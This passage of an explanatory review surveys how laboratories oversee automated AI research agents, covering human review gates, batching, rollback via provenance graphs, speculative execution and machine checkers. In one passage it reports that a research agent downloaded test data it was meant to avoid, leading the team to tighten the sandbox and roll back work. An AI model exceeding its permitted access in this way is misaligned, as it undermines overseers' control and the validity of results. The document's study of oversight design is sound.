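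The system also separates the working context, which holds facts that may affect whether a task counts as complete, from the research context, which holds hypotheses, exploratory notes and outside material that do not yet have that status. Raw logs and unreviewed notes go into an archive, and the software doesn't put them directly into agents' prompts. A research gate needs a similar restriction on what agents can read. The restriction still has gaps in Nguyen and Tran's system because some paths through the software do not yet include the component that assembles each agent's context.

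A person must approve any lesson from past runs before agents can reuse it as guidance. A case enters the rollback queue when a high-risk check fails, when a challenge confirms that a result is invalid, or when weak evidence comes to light after an agent has put its claim together. A human operator reads the queue, decides what the rollback should cover and carries it out if the case warrants it. The system logs whether it has returned to a safe state. A laboratory that wanted a person to accept every result could have a person do the verifier's job.

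Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Their data include 1,801 verification events, but only 17 came from production work, and of those the gate passed nine and blocked eight. The queue has never handled a real rollback, and nobody has run the same agents without the gate for comparison. A separate rule-based checker ran alongside the gate, though its flags were advisory. It flagged 518 cases as risky, and the gate had blocked two of them. An operator who had to investigate every flag would soon stop taking them seriously.

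### Five gates in a medical review

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, put people at the gates themselves. Their system automates systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the studies on a medical question, in ten stages that run from the choice of topic to checks on the finished manuscript. A person has to make five decisions along the way:

1. which patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes the review covers, and which studies qualify;
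2. what to do with studies on which the model's screening decisions disagree;
3. whether to compare treatments in pairs or as a network;
4. how certain the evidence is, on a standard scale called GRADE;
5. what the findings mean for clinical practice.

Each stage passes the next one a file in a set format, such as a spreadsheet of screening decisions, so a reviewer can see what the next stage is about to receive. So far the documentation only describes these formats, and no program rejects a file that breaks them.

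Lin and Yeh explain that if each of the ten stages were right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. They consider this figure much too pessimistic, since people correct some errors at the gates and many errors don't compound. But a study that the model wrongly excludes at screening is missing from every later stage. The screening gate catches only some of these errors, because the model screens each abstract twice and a person settles only the disagreements. If the model wrongly excludes a study both times, the person at that gate doesn't review it.

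Lin and Yeh also admit that the benefit of the gates is untested, and they report no validation data. They acknowledge that otto-SR, a rival system that aims at full automation, has reproduced 12 published reviews, with results suggesting that machines can beat people at individual tasks. They therefore describe their gates as a way to build trust in reviews of new questions, not as a proven improvement in quality. They leave it to their next study to find out whether human oversight makes the pipeline more or less accurate.

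### A test of gates in social science

Better evidence comes from *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which compared an automated social-science pipeline with and without gates. Without gates, agents did everything from choosing a question to writing up the answer. With gates, a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and publication. The gated version also used fixed code, instead of code written by the model, to build the datasets and run the statistics. Three experts assessed each run and found critical failures, such as invented references or questions that the data could not answer, in 72 of 100 ungated runs and 16 of 100 gated ones. The gap was widest, at 88% against 16%, for a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Language models have probably seen very little about these registers in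 training.

The gates may not account for all of the improvement, because the fixed code changed at the same time. A further 80 runs suggested that the gates and the code each help independently. A person could also end a gated run by refusing approval, so some of the improvement may come from stopping bad work, which is a gate's purpose, rather than from producing better work. Even with the gates, 35% of runs lacked a credible strategy for showing cause and effect. Each run was also separate from the others, so the experiment measured failures within projects but not cascades between them.

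### What waiting costs

Suppose agents have the four-hour cycle of the running example, a review takes 24 hours from submission to verdict, and the project lasts 120 hours. Without a gate, the agents can run 120/4 = 30 experiments in sequence, each building on the last. If a person has to accept each result before the next experiment starts, each experiment takes 4 + 24 = 28 hours, and the agents can complete only 120/28 ≈ 4. Faster agents would barely help, since even agents that worked instantly would complete only five.

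Reviewing in batches recovers some of the depth. Agents run k generations freely and then stop until a person has reviewed all of them together. If a batch takes as long to review as a single result, one round takes 4k + 24 hours, and the chain grows by

120k/(4k + 24)

links in 120 hours. With three generations per batch, that is 360/36 = 10. The price is that an error can spread inside the batch. With a fan-out of two, a fault in the first result of a batch has at most 2 + 4 = 6 experiments downstream of it when the agents stop.

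| Generations per batch | Links in 120 hours | Most descendants of one faulty result at the end of its review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every result gated) | 4.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 62 |
| No gate | 30 | 126 |

(The link counts are average rates. With batches of three, the reviewer has accepted nine links after exactly 120 hours, and three more are waiting.)

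Each additional generation adds fewer links than the one before, but from the second onwards it more than doubles the number of descendants. Small batches therefore offer the best trade-off between links and descendants, provided that the assumption about review time holds. That assumption is roughly right if most of the 24 hours is time in the queue. If the wait is 23 hours and each result takes an hour to read, a batch of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 results takes 30 hours to review, and the chain still reaches 8.6 links. But if each link needs 24 hours of a person's work, a batch of three links takes 72 hours, and the chain reaches 4.3 links, the same as with a gate on every result.

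A gate reduces output much less than depth, because an agent that has submitted a result can work on a question that doesn't depend on it. With only one question, the agent works for four hours in every 28. With seven unrelated questions, it can work all the time, running one experiment on each in turn and returning to the first after 28 hours, just as the verdict arrives. In 120 hours it completes 30 experiments, as many as it would without a gate, but they form seven chains of about four experiments each.

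In practice, some output would be lost as well. A team may not have seven questions worth asking, and the seventh may be less promising than the next step on the first. Some discoveries also need many steps that build on one another. At 28 hours a link, the NVIDIA agents' chain of 73 pieces of code would have taken 85 days instead of less than 12. But some of the most useful independent work tests the result awaiting review. An agent can repeat the experiment from other random starting points or try it on new data, which gives the reviewer more evidence.

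### Limits on unreviewed work

If the agents always have questions to work on, the reviewer becomes the bottleneck. Nine such agents submit 54 results a day, so a reviewer who checks eight a day builds up a backlog and soon takes longer than 24 hours to return a verdict. The 24-hour review in the calculation is realistic only if something limits the queue.

One solution is to cap the number of results awaiting review. When the queue is full, no agent may submit another result until the reviewer has cleared one. The wait is the length of the queue divided by the rate at which the reviewer clears it. At eight results a day, a cap of eight limits the wait to one day and a cap of 24 limits it to three. Once the queue is full, the nine agents can submit only eight results a day in total, so the laboratory has to hire more reviewers, submit only its better results or leave agents idle. Without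 the cap, it would be just as short of reviewers, but the shortage would appear as a backlog that is never cleared.

A laboratory can also limit how agents use unreviewed results that are already in circulation. It might forbid any experiment that would add a fourth consecutive unreviewed result to a chain. This has much the same effect as batches of three, but agents on other chains can continue working. Or it might let only two experiments use a result before a person has checked it. Such limits reduce exposure without requiring people to review everything, but the software has to track what each experiment relies on.

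### Gates at selected points

Many supporters of human gates don't want one on every result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds agents, describes three common arrangements. Some agents pause for approval before doing anything consequential, some act and then show a person the result before committing it, and some run freely until a warning sign, such as low confidence or an irreversible operation, makes them halt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action as agents take longer chains of actions. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and would relax the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

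A research pipeline can hold a result for review just before it is widely reused. One or two experiments may use the result unreviewed, but a person has to check it before it becomes everyone's baseline. If a few results attract most of the reuse, this rule requires few reviews and prevents the largest cascades of errors. It doesn't catch false failures, because later experiments don't build on them, so they never reach the level of reuse that triggers a review.

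A large training run is another obvious place for a gate, since it is expensive and hard to undo. In the 71% example, the gate would have come at 17:00. A reviewer who looked only at agent D's recipe would have approved it, so the gate works only if it includes a check of every unreviewed result the run depends on. Bodkin and colleagues define the unit of review similarly. They count everything that serves one purpose as a single "contribution", even if it took hundreds of agent runs, and they hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results responsible for all of it.

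Shared code needs a gate because a mistake in a common helper function reaches every agent within a cycle. Programmers have long used pull requests for this purpose. A pull request is a proposed change that usually waits for a colleague's approval before it is merged into the shared code. Publication needs a gate because a laboratory can't control what outsiders build on a published claim.

Some evidence suggests that a few well-placed gates work better than many. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a 23-stage research pipeline, from none to approval at every stage, on ten machine-learning topics. It reports that stepping in at a few important decisions, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment, produced better results than either extreme. The comparison measured the quality of the finished papers, not how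 many errors each arrangement would have let through to later projects.

The same system can adjust its own gates, pausing more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it and going ahead without approval where the researcher nearly always approves. This saves attention if the approvals were carefully considered, but the system also stops pausing if a tired researcher has been approving everything.

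Zhu and colleagues offer a formula for how much of a person's oversight should go to a gate at a given stage, with the rest going to general supervision:

share at the gate = (1/A) × ln(χnA/Z).

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates at that stage, χ measures how closely those candidates cluster in quality, A is the productivity of attention spent at the gate, and Z is the productivity of attention spent on general supervision. The share rises with n because more candidates take more work to fit together. If χnA is no greater than Z, the best share is zero and the stage should run without a gate. Zhu and colleagues chose the simplest equations that would yield these patterns, so the formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for calculating a number.

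### When review turns into approval

The main objection to holding results for human review is that reviewers begin to approve work they haven't examined when agents produce more than they can read. This happens even if no agent tries to sway them.

The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month at the start of 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

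The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers did not do twice as much careful reviewing. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. An approval without comment isn't proof of inattention, since some changes need no comment, but the proportion of such changes is unlikely to have grown so quickly.

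He and colleagues also measured how long pull requests took from first commit to merge. Among those that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak and more than 73 in 2026. Careful review never returned to its old speed, and the company kept up by letting most of its work skip careful review.

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers will merge bad work as readily as good. The revert rate is more informative, because a revert means somebody found a merged change bad enough to undo. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Together these figures are reasonable evidence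 that quality did not suddenly collapse when careful review became rarer. That gives some support to sceptics about gates. Perhaps the missing comments would have prevented few reverts, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults.

However, He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. They also estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, even though the share fell. The rates are even less reassuring for research. Faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, whereas a miscounted benchmark score breaks nothing. A low rate of withdrawn results in a research pipeline could therefore mean either that the results are good or that nobody is checking them.

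The company had not tried to hold work back until someone had read it properly. Its target counted merged pull requests, so engineers had a strong incentive to seek quick approvals, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. The case is strong evidence that review becomes less strict when managers reward volume, but weaker evidence against a review gate with a capped queue, which would have made the developers wait.

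Surveys suggest that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers blame fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews partly on larger and more numerous AI-assisted changes. Those who used AI to help them review did not find it easier to keep up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, 60.7% of respondents considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers at least a minor problem, and 25.9% considered them a major one.

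A review step can be worse than none if reviewers approve work without reading it. Ding and colleagues complain that designers of research systems often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. An unchecked result can then look as if a person has verified it, and later readers will trust it more than they would a raw forum post.

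Bodkin and colleagues also hold that approval without understanding is meaningless, and they propose testing whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to produce their answers. The meeting would resemble a doctoral thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the laboratory would have to pause the release of every system that depended on it, including for internal use, until someone could. After repeated failures, the laboratory would have to roll back earlier releases.

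The auditors would need to sample only a fraction of the work. If the responsible people don't understand a quarter of what they have approved, 17 random audits have a 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate is 5%, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Sampling on this scale can reveal that reviewers in general have stopped understanding what they approve. It would probably miss a single false baseline among hundreds of results, so the reviewer who checks each result before release still has to catch it.

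## The case for letting work continue and undoing it if a result fails

A gate delays every result to catch the ones that are wrong. The alternative is optimistic reuse, in which agents build on a result immediately while someone checks it. If the check fails, the laboratory discards or redoes the work that relied on it.

The strongest argument for this is that it saves a lot of time even when a fair number of results are faulty. Suppose that a cycle takes four hours and a review 24, that one result in ten is faulty, and that the reviewer catches every fault. With a gate on every result, each attempt at a link in the chain takes 28 hours and nine in ten succeed. A sound link therefore takes 28/0.9 ≈ 31 hours on average, and a 120-hour project produces about 3.9 of them. Without a gate, an attempt takes four hours. If it is faulty, the agents spend another 24 hours building on it before the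 verdict arrives, and then they have to redo it. The average time per sound link, T, is therefore

T = 4 + 0.1 × (24 + T),

which gives about 7.1 hours per link, or 17 sound links in 120 hours. (The reviewer would still be checking the last few.)

Without the gate, the agents discard 44% of their experiments, compared with 10% with it. At the Anthropic project's price of $22 per agent-hour, a sound link costs about $156 instead of $98. Many laboratories would pay 60% more to get more than four times as far in a week.

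The calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps up. A single chain produces six results a day, which one person can check, but nine agents produce 54. It also assumes that the laboratory's provenance record is good enough to find everything that relied on a faulty result, however late the verdict comes.

### Tracing what relied on a result

The record is a directed graph. Each result is a node, and an arrow runs from each input to the result that used it. Withdrawing a result takes six steps.

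1. When an agent posts a result, the software records which data, code and earlier results went into it, and which version of each.
2. A reviewer marks a result as invalid. The software adds this to the record without deleting anything. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), for example, a design for agents with long-term memory, treats a revocation as a new version of the agent's state, so people can still see what the agent relied on earlier.
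3. The software follows the arrows out of the invalid result to everything that used it directly, then follows the arrows out of those results, and continues until it runs out of arrows.
4. For each result it reaches, it checks whether the remaining inputs are enough to justify the result.
5. Agents discard or rerun whatever has lost its justification, starting with the results closest to the fault. The research agents in *EviGraph* (2026) repair a weak node first and then regenerate the nodes below it in order of dependency.
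6. The software rejects late arrivals. An experiment that began before the withdrawal may finish hours after it, and its result must not slip in. Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AstronOS*, handle this by recording which version of the accepted facts each step started from. If the facts have changed by the time the step finishes, the system rejects the result unless it can rework the result against the current version and check it again.

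The method is almost fifty years old. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Doyle (1978) described a component that stores a program's reasons for its beliefs and uses them to update the beliefs consistently. The fuller account, *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), starts from the premise that a reasoning program has to make assumptions to act and has to revise its beliefs when it finds a contradiction. An agent that uses an unreviewed result is likewise acting on an assumption it may have to revise. Doyle later noted that the method isn't limited to beliefs, because it needs only a record of which results the program computed from which others.

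These systems label each belief "in" or "out". According to an overview from the University at Buffalo, a program can follow the arcs forward from an assumption to find everything derived from it, or backward from a conclusion to find the assumptions behind it. Withdrawing a result requires the forward search. The backward search would help a reviewer who has only agent D's recipe discover that it depends on an unchecked figure of 71%.

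### Six results, one of them wrong

In the following invented example, agents are studying a training method, M. Result 1 turns out to be wrong because some test questions had leaked into the training data.

| Result | What it is | What it needs | After the withdrawal of result 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test on dataset X in which M beats the baseline | Nothing earlier | Withdrawn |
| 2 | A test on dataset Y, with separate code, in which M beats the baseline | Nothing earlier | Stands |
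| 3 | The claim that M beats the baseline | 1 or 2 | Stands, because of 2 |
| 4 | The best learning rate for M, chosen from the measurements in 1 | 1 | Falls |
| 5 | A training recipe that uses M at that learning rate | 3 and 4 | Falls, because 4 has fallen |
| 6 | A trial of M on a larger model at the default learning rate | 3 | Stands |

The arrows from result 1 lead to 3 and 4. From 3 they lead to 5 and 6, and from 4 to 5 again. The search therefore reaches four results, but discarding them all would lose 3 and 6 unnecessarily. Instead, the software checks the four in order. Result 3 has two support sets, {1} and {2}, either of which is enough, so it is still supported. Result 4 has only {1}, so it loses its support. Result 5 does too, because its only set, {3, 4}, is no longer complete. Result 6 needs only 3, so it is still supported. An agent now has to repeat 1 without the leak, and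 then 4 and 5.

Result 3 now has one test supporting it instead of two, but the graph records only that it still stands. A person may want to ask for another test before anyone relies on it.

The second source has to be independent of the first. If both tests had used the same faulty helper function, result 2 would be as worthless as result 1. The record can account for this if the helper function has its own node, with arrows to both tests. The software also has to ignore circular support, as Doyle's system did. Otherwise two claims that cite each other would both stay accepted after the evidence for them was gone.

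Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, measured the benefit of support sets on artificial research graphs. They compared their ledger with a simple search that flags everything downstream of a withdrawn result. The search wrongly flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient source. The ledger made no errors in 815 test events, but Kumar and colleagues generated the graphs to match its rules, so this mainly shows that the software works as designed. In an archive of 300,000 records, the ledger traced the consequences of a change in 0.2 seconds and saved the new version in about a minute, which is negligible compared with a review that takes hours.

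### Errors in the record

A search can only follow the dependencies that someone recorded. *Eureka* (2026), a design for teams of scientific agents, includes a short proof that a conclusion can stay active after its premise has failed if the record lacks the link between them. It recommends recording too many dependencies rather than too few, because an unnecessary one leads only to some recomputation.

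Even a few missing links can leave many invalid statements in place. When Kumar and colleagues removed 5% of the true links from their artificial graphs, 17.2% of the statements that should have been withdrawn were not. With 10% removed, the figure was 24.2%. These percentages are higher than the percentages of missing links because a claim may need several inputs, and losing the link to any one of them is enough to leave the claim, and whatever rests on it, in place when that input fails.

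Superfluous links were also harmful. Adding 10% false links, with no true ones missing, left 23.4% of the invalid statements in place because the false links looked like alternative sources of support. *Eureka*'s advice is therefore sound for inputs that a result needs, but a laboratory should be strict about what it records as an alternative source of support.

Software can capture some links automatically, such as which files a program imported. Only the agent can report others, such as which finding led it to try something. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested how reliable a model's own account of its evidence is. The model, Claude Sonnet, built a knowledge graph from 300 abstracts on cancer research, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. For each item it added, the model had to list the sets of evidence that would each be enough to support that item. Choudhary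 then removed evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still derive the same item from what was left.

The lists were fairly accurate for narrow claims, such as that two names refer to the same gene. They agreed with the test 68% of the time after the retractions and 85% after a second kind of deletion. For summaries of several sentences, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time, almost always by keeping a summary that should have been removed. The model had given one list for the whole summary, so evidence for a single sentence was enough to keep all the others. When Choudhary asked for a separate list for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%. The first summary figures rest on only 32 summaries, but the fix takes little extra work and also applies to research reports, where an agent that reports three findings should list the evidence for each one separately.

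A clean-up based on these lists can work well. Before the clean-up, 32% to 37% of searches of the graph returned something invalid. When Choudhary relied on the lists for everything except the summaries, this fell below 1%, and searches still returned at least 99.8% of the valid material they should have.

### Replaying the sound steps

A laboratory could avoid tracing dependencies by rebuilding everything without the faulty result. This is expensive, and it fails if agents don't repeat their work exactly. Choudhary built the graph twice from the same documents and found 29,475 differences between the two versions. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers accounted for only 6,248 differences. Anyone comparing a rebuilt graph with the old one would have struggled to tell the effect of the retractions from chance variation.

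Selective replay reuses the sound steps and reruns only the others. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves an agent's state after each step. A user can load a chosen number of steps from an earlier run and continue live from there. The feature was built for developers who want to change one instruction and see its effect while everything before it stays the same. After a result is withdrawn, the same feature could restore the work up to the fault. In the six-result example, agents would keep results 2, 3 and 6 and rerun only 1, 4 and 5.

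The older truth maintenance systems had this advantage too. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) treats the record of past inferences as a cache, so a program never has to make the same inference twice. In *EULER* (2026), agents translate a problem into another branch of mathematics, prove something there and translate the conclusion back. If the translation back fails, the system withdraws the conclusions that used it but keeps the theorems from the other branch, which may have taken a lot of work to prove.

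### A warning from databases

Database designers met the same problem when they let many programs use one database at once. One program might change an account balance, and another might read the new balance before the first has finished. If the first program then fails, the database restores the old balance. Because the second program has used a balance that is no longer valid, the database has to cancel that program too, along with any program that read its output, in a process called a cascading abort.

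The University of Washington's *Avoiding Cascading Aborts*, a page of course material, gives two reasons to prevent cascading aborts: the bookkeeping is complex, and nobody controls how many programs the database will have to cancel. The remedy is to let programs read only committed data, so no program can use another's result until the program that produced it has finished successfully.

Anyone who argues for optimistic reuse has to explain why research should be treated differently from databases. The usual answer would be that the wait is longer. A database program often finishes in a fraction of a second, so waiting for it barely delays others, whereas a research result may wait a day for its reviewer.

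Databases also have an optimistic method, called optimistic concurrency control, which both *AstronOS* and *AutoResearch* draw on. A program makes tentative changes, and the database checks for conflicts before making them permanent. If other programs cannot read the tentative changes, only one program's work is lost when a check fails. Agents lose this protection when they post unreviewed findings in a shared forum.

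### Running ahead of the verifier

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies optimistic reuse to AI agents. It describes a runtime, developed at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, that executes tasks a language model has divided into a graph of subtasks. When a subtask finishes, Sherlock starts the subtasks that depend on it, using the unverified output, while a verifier checks that output in the background. The verifier makes further calls to language models, which might criticise the answer, debate it or compare it with other attempts.

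If the verifier leaves the output unchanged, the work that depended on it stands. If the verifier revises the output, Sherlock measures how similar the two versions are and keeps the dependent work if the difference is slight. Otherwise, it discards that work and reruns it with the new version. For mathematics and code, the quick similarity measures did no better than chance, so Sherlock doesn't use them and defaults to a full rollback.

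Verifying every subtask would be too expensive, since a single check can multiply a subtask's cost by up to 53. Sherlock therefore verifies the subtasks where deliberately inserted faults tended to do the most damage, and picks the best-value verifier for each.

On three benchmarks, accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than without verification. This gain comes from the verifiers. The contribution of running ahead is to reduce the time they take:

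| Benchmark | Reduction in average time until all subtasks finish | Reduction in average time until the verified answer |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The savings are measured against the same system when it waits for each verifier. The verified answer arrives later than the unverified one, so a user who needs the check before acting gets only the smaller saving. At the 99th percentile of running time on the mathematics tasks, running ahead saved only about 5% on either measure. Verification also cost 26.0% less than with a rival method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error, but that saving comes from Sherlock's choice of verifiers, and running ahead adds cost whenever it leads to a rollback.

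Ro and colleagues justify letting work continue before it is verified by pointing out that verifiers rarely change the output. For instructions, code and mathematics, the verified output commonly matched the original in more than 60 to 80% of cases. For tasks that use tools, the figure fell to between 10 and 13% with some verifiers, so most of the work done before verification would be wasted. The higher figures support the claim that most outputs pass verification, but they come from short tasks and a small, eight-billion-parameter model. Nobody knows whether research findings pass at a similar rate.

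### What may start early

Discarding a result is a complete remedy only if the work did nothing outside the system. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, a June paper from Amazon's cloud business AWS, turns this into a rule. A step may start early only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no side effects. It only reads or generates text, for example, so discarding its output costs nothing but the computation.
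- It is idempotent, meaning that running it again with the right input overwrites whatever the wrong run left behind.
- The system holds its effect back until the check has passed, as when an agent writes an email but leaves it in the drafts folder.

A step that fails all three, such as charging a card, has to wait, no matter how likely the check is to succeed. Fareed applies this test before weighing benefits against drawbacks.

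Training a small model in a sandbox is easy to undo. A leaderboard update can be undone by replacing the score with a corrected one, provided nobody acted on the old score in the meantime. A paper can be undone only while the laboratory holds it back from publication. Posting to a shared forum is hard to undo, because other agents may read the post within minutes and deleting it can't undo everything they take from it. A forum could show speculative findings only to the agents working on that line of research, or at least label them as provisional and record who read them.

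Fareed's system goes further than Sherlock by starting a child before its parent has produced anything, using a guess at the parent's output. So far the method has been tested only in simulations, which confirm that its formulas behave as derived. It also excludes workflows that change shape as they run, for instance by looping or creating new agents, as much automated research does. Neither limitation affects the rule about side effects.

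### The break-even

If a result is faulty, the experiments that descend from it are wasted. The expected waste from building on an unchecked result is therefore the error rate multiplied by the number of descendants when review ends. With nine agents, a four-hour cycle and a fan-out of two, a result has six descendants after eight hours and 41 after 24. At a 10% error rate, the expected waste is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 experiments if review takes eight hours and 0.1 × 41 = 4.1 if it takes 24, so tripling the review time increases the expected waste almost sevenfold.

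Ro and colleagues use nearly the same formula. They multiply the chance that the verifier disagrees by the cost of all the work done ahead of verification, and they include the cost of verifying that work.

Whether the waste is worth it depends on the value of finishing early. Let e be the chance that an experiment rests on a fault, C the cost of the experiment if the laboratory has to discard it, and V the value of having a sound result now instead of after the review. Starting early pays on average if

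(1 − e) × V > e × C.

With four agent-hours at $22 each, C is $88. At e = 10%, V must exceed 0.1 × 88/0.9 ≈ $10. If each discarded experiment also takes half an hour of a person's time at $100 an hour, C rises to $138 and V must exceed about $15. Both thresholds are low for a laboratory in a hurry. Fareed's method has the same structure but lets the operator demand a larger margin. On its most cautious setting, the expected gain must be at least C, which in the first case requires V to be at least $108.

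However, e is 10% only for an experiment that depends on one unreviewed result. If review takes 24 hours and agents keep building, a new experiment depends on a chain of six unreviewed results, and the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%. V must then exceed $78. If review takes eight hours, the chain contains only two unreviewed results, the chance is 19%, and V must exceed about $21. Slow review therefore lowers the expected value of each new experiment as well as increasing the number at risk.

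V also depends on what else the agents could be doing. If they have other good questions to work on, they lose little by waiting, because the advantage of running ahead is only how much more the next step on this line is worth than the best alternative. If they would be idle, V may be well above the cost of an experiment. If the next step is a week-long training run, C is so large that the laboratory should wait even though the run has no side effects.

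### Searching for faults with and without a trail

The provenance record can also help people find the fault. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from Stanford University, describes a research system that saves every query, report and version of the code in a tree of checkpoints. Separate audit agents can search this tree, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis.

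To test the auditors, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of altered claims an auditor found with the share of its flags that were correct. With the checkpoints, auditors running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965, which implies they found at least 23 of the 25 altered claims. With only the written report, they scored 0.268, which implies they found about four to eight. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

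How the record is organised also matters. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems that had kept records, and auditors did worse. In one, a report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file that held the true figure. In the other, all three auditors missed that a warning had been removed, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

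The records helped people too. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that Queen and colleagues had put into a paper. The four with an audit agent and the checkpoints found 3.5 of the inserted errors on average, and the four with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The difference is large, but the groups are tiny and the experiment can't separate the effect of the records from that of the audit agent.

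In one real rollback, an audit agent discovered that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round of research in which this had happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, tightened the sandbox and reran the research from round six. They discarded everything after the checkpoint, which is easy when the work forms a single sequence. If nine agents had been building on one another's results, this would also have discarded a good deal of sound work.

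In the audit experiment, the altered claims contradicted the records, so an auditor could find them by comparing the two. Agent A's 71% would have been harder to catch because the script did print 71%, and the record would match the claim. An auditor would have to suspect the script itself. Queen and colleagues say that their scores measure the detection of errors in the traces, not scientific correctness.

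### When the verifier is a person

Sherlock's verifiers are models whose calls take seconds, and Sherlock lets agents run ahead only while the verifier is working. This limit is strict with such a fast verifier, but with a person who takes a day it allows six generations and 41 descendants, so the laboratory needs another limit. Sherlock also lets users set a budget for speculative work. If a laboratory accepted an expected waste of $100 per result, it could allow about 11 descendants at a 10% error rate and $88 per experiment. The agents would have to stop in the middle of the third generation, after about 12 hours, and do something else until the reviewer finishes.

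A slow verdict also makes the check harder. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which argues for building provenance into research agents from the start, holds that delayed verification does more harm downstream than through the delay itself. It notes that independent evaluators of The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, needed about as much expert effort to find its failures as original research takes. A reviewer without a trail of evidence like DiscoveryAgent's may have to reconstruct a day-old experiment from scratch, which could take far longer than the hour assumed here.

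The reviewer may also find it harder to reject a result once other work depends on it. Rejecting a result with 41 descendants means telling colleagues that they have lost most of yesterday's work, rather than a single experiment. None of these experiments tested whether this affects people's judgment, because the subtasks were checked by language models, which don't face that social pressure.

The most serious difference is that a person may never give a verdict. Sherlock starts a verifier for every subtask it has selected, so each of those speculative steps soon ends in acceptance or rollback. With one reviewer for nine agents, most results stay provisional while agents keep building on them, and the rollback system can't undo faults that nobody has found. The provenance graph shows which of these results have the most descendants, so the reviewer can start with those. For the rest, the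 laboratory has to set a delayed gate that stops agents from using a result once it has been provisional for a fixed time.

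## The case for having machines check results before reuse

People check results far more slowly than agents produce them, so the agents have to wait if a person must check every result before reuse, and most results go unchecked if people review them afterwards. Supporters of machine checking want a checker as fast as the agents. They propose that a program check each result before reuse, using tests that people have set, and that a person look only at the results the program rejects or can't judge.

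If a machine check takes half an hour, each link in a chain takes 4.5 hours with the four-hour cycle. Agents that wait for every verdict then complete about 27 links in 120 hours, compared with 30 with no checks and four with a day's wait for a person. The nine agents' daily output needs 27 hours of checking, so two machines can do the work of seven reviewers. If the program passes one result in ten to a person, that is five or six a day, which one reviewer can handle. A laboratory that doubles its agents can also double its checkers the same day.

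The case for machine checking depends on how reliable the checks are. Once a machine has accepted a result, agents treat it as settled and people have little reason to look at it again. An error that gets through may therefore spread further than one in a forum post that everyone knows is unchecked.

### Leaving the agent alone overnight

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued for this arrangement in March 2026 from his own experience. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months tuning the training of GPT-2, a small language model, by hand. He then gave the job to an agent for one night, and it found fine adjustments he had missed. Some of them affected one another, and a systematic search catches such interactions more easily than a person does. He concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck" wherever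 an objective measure exists. He also thinks researchers at the major laboratories trust their intuition too much.

Karpathy himself doesn't expect the models' gains in coding and other easily checked work to carry over smoothly to areas that are harder to measure, and says that "anything that feels softer" is worse. Much research is soft in this sense. For example, it is harder for a program to check whether an experiment supports the conclusion somebody drew from it than to measure a model's error.

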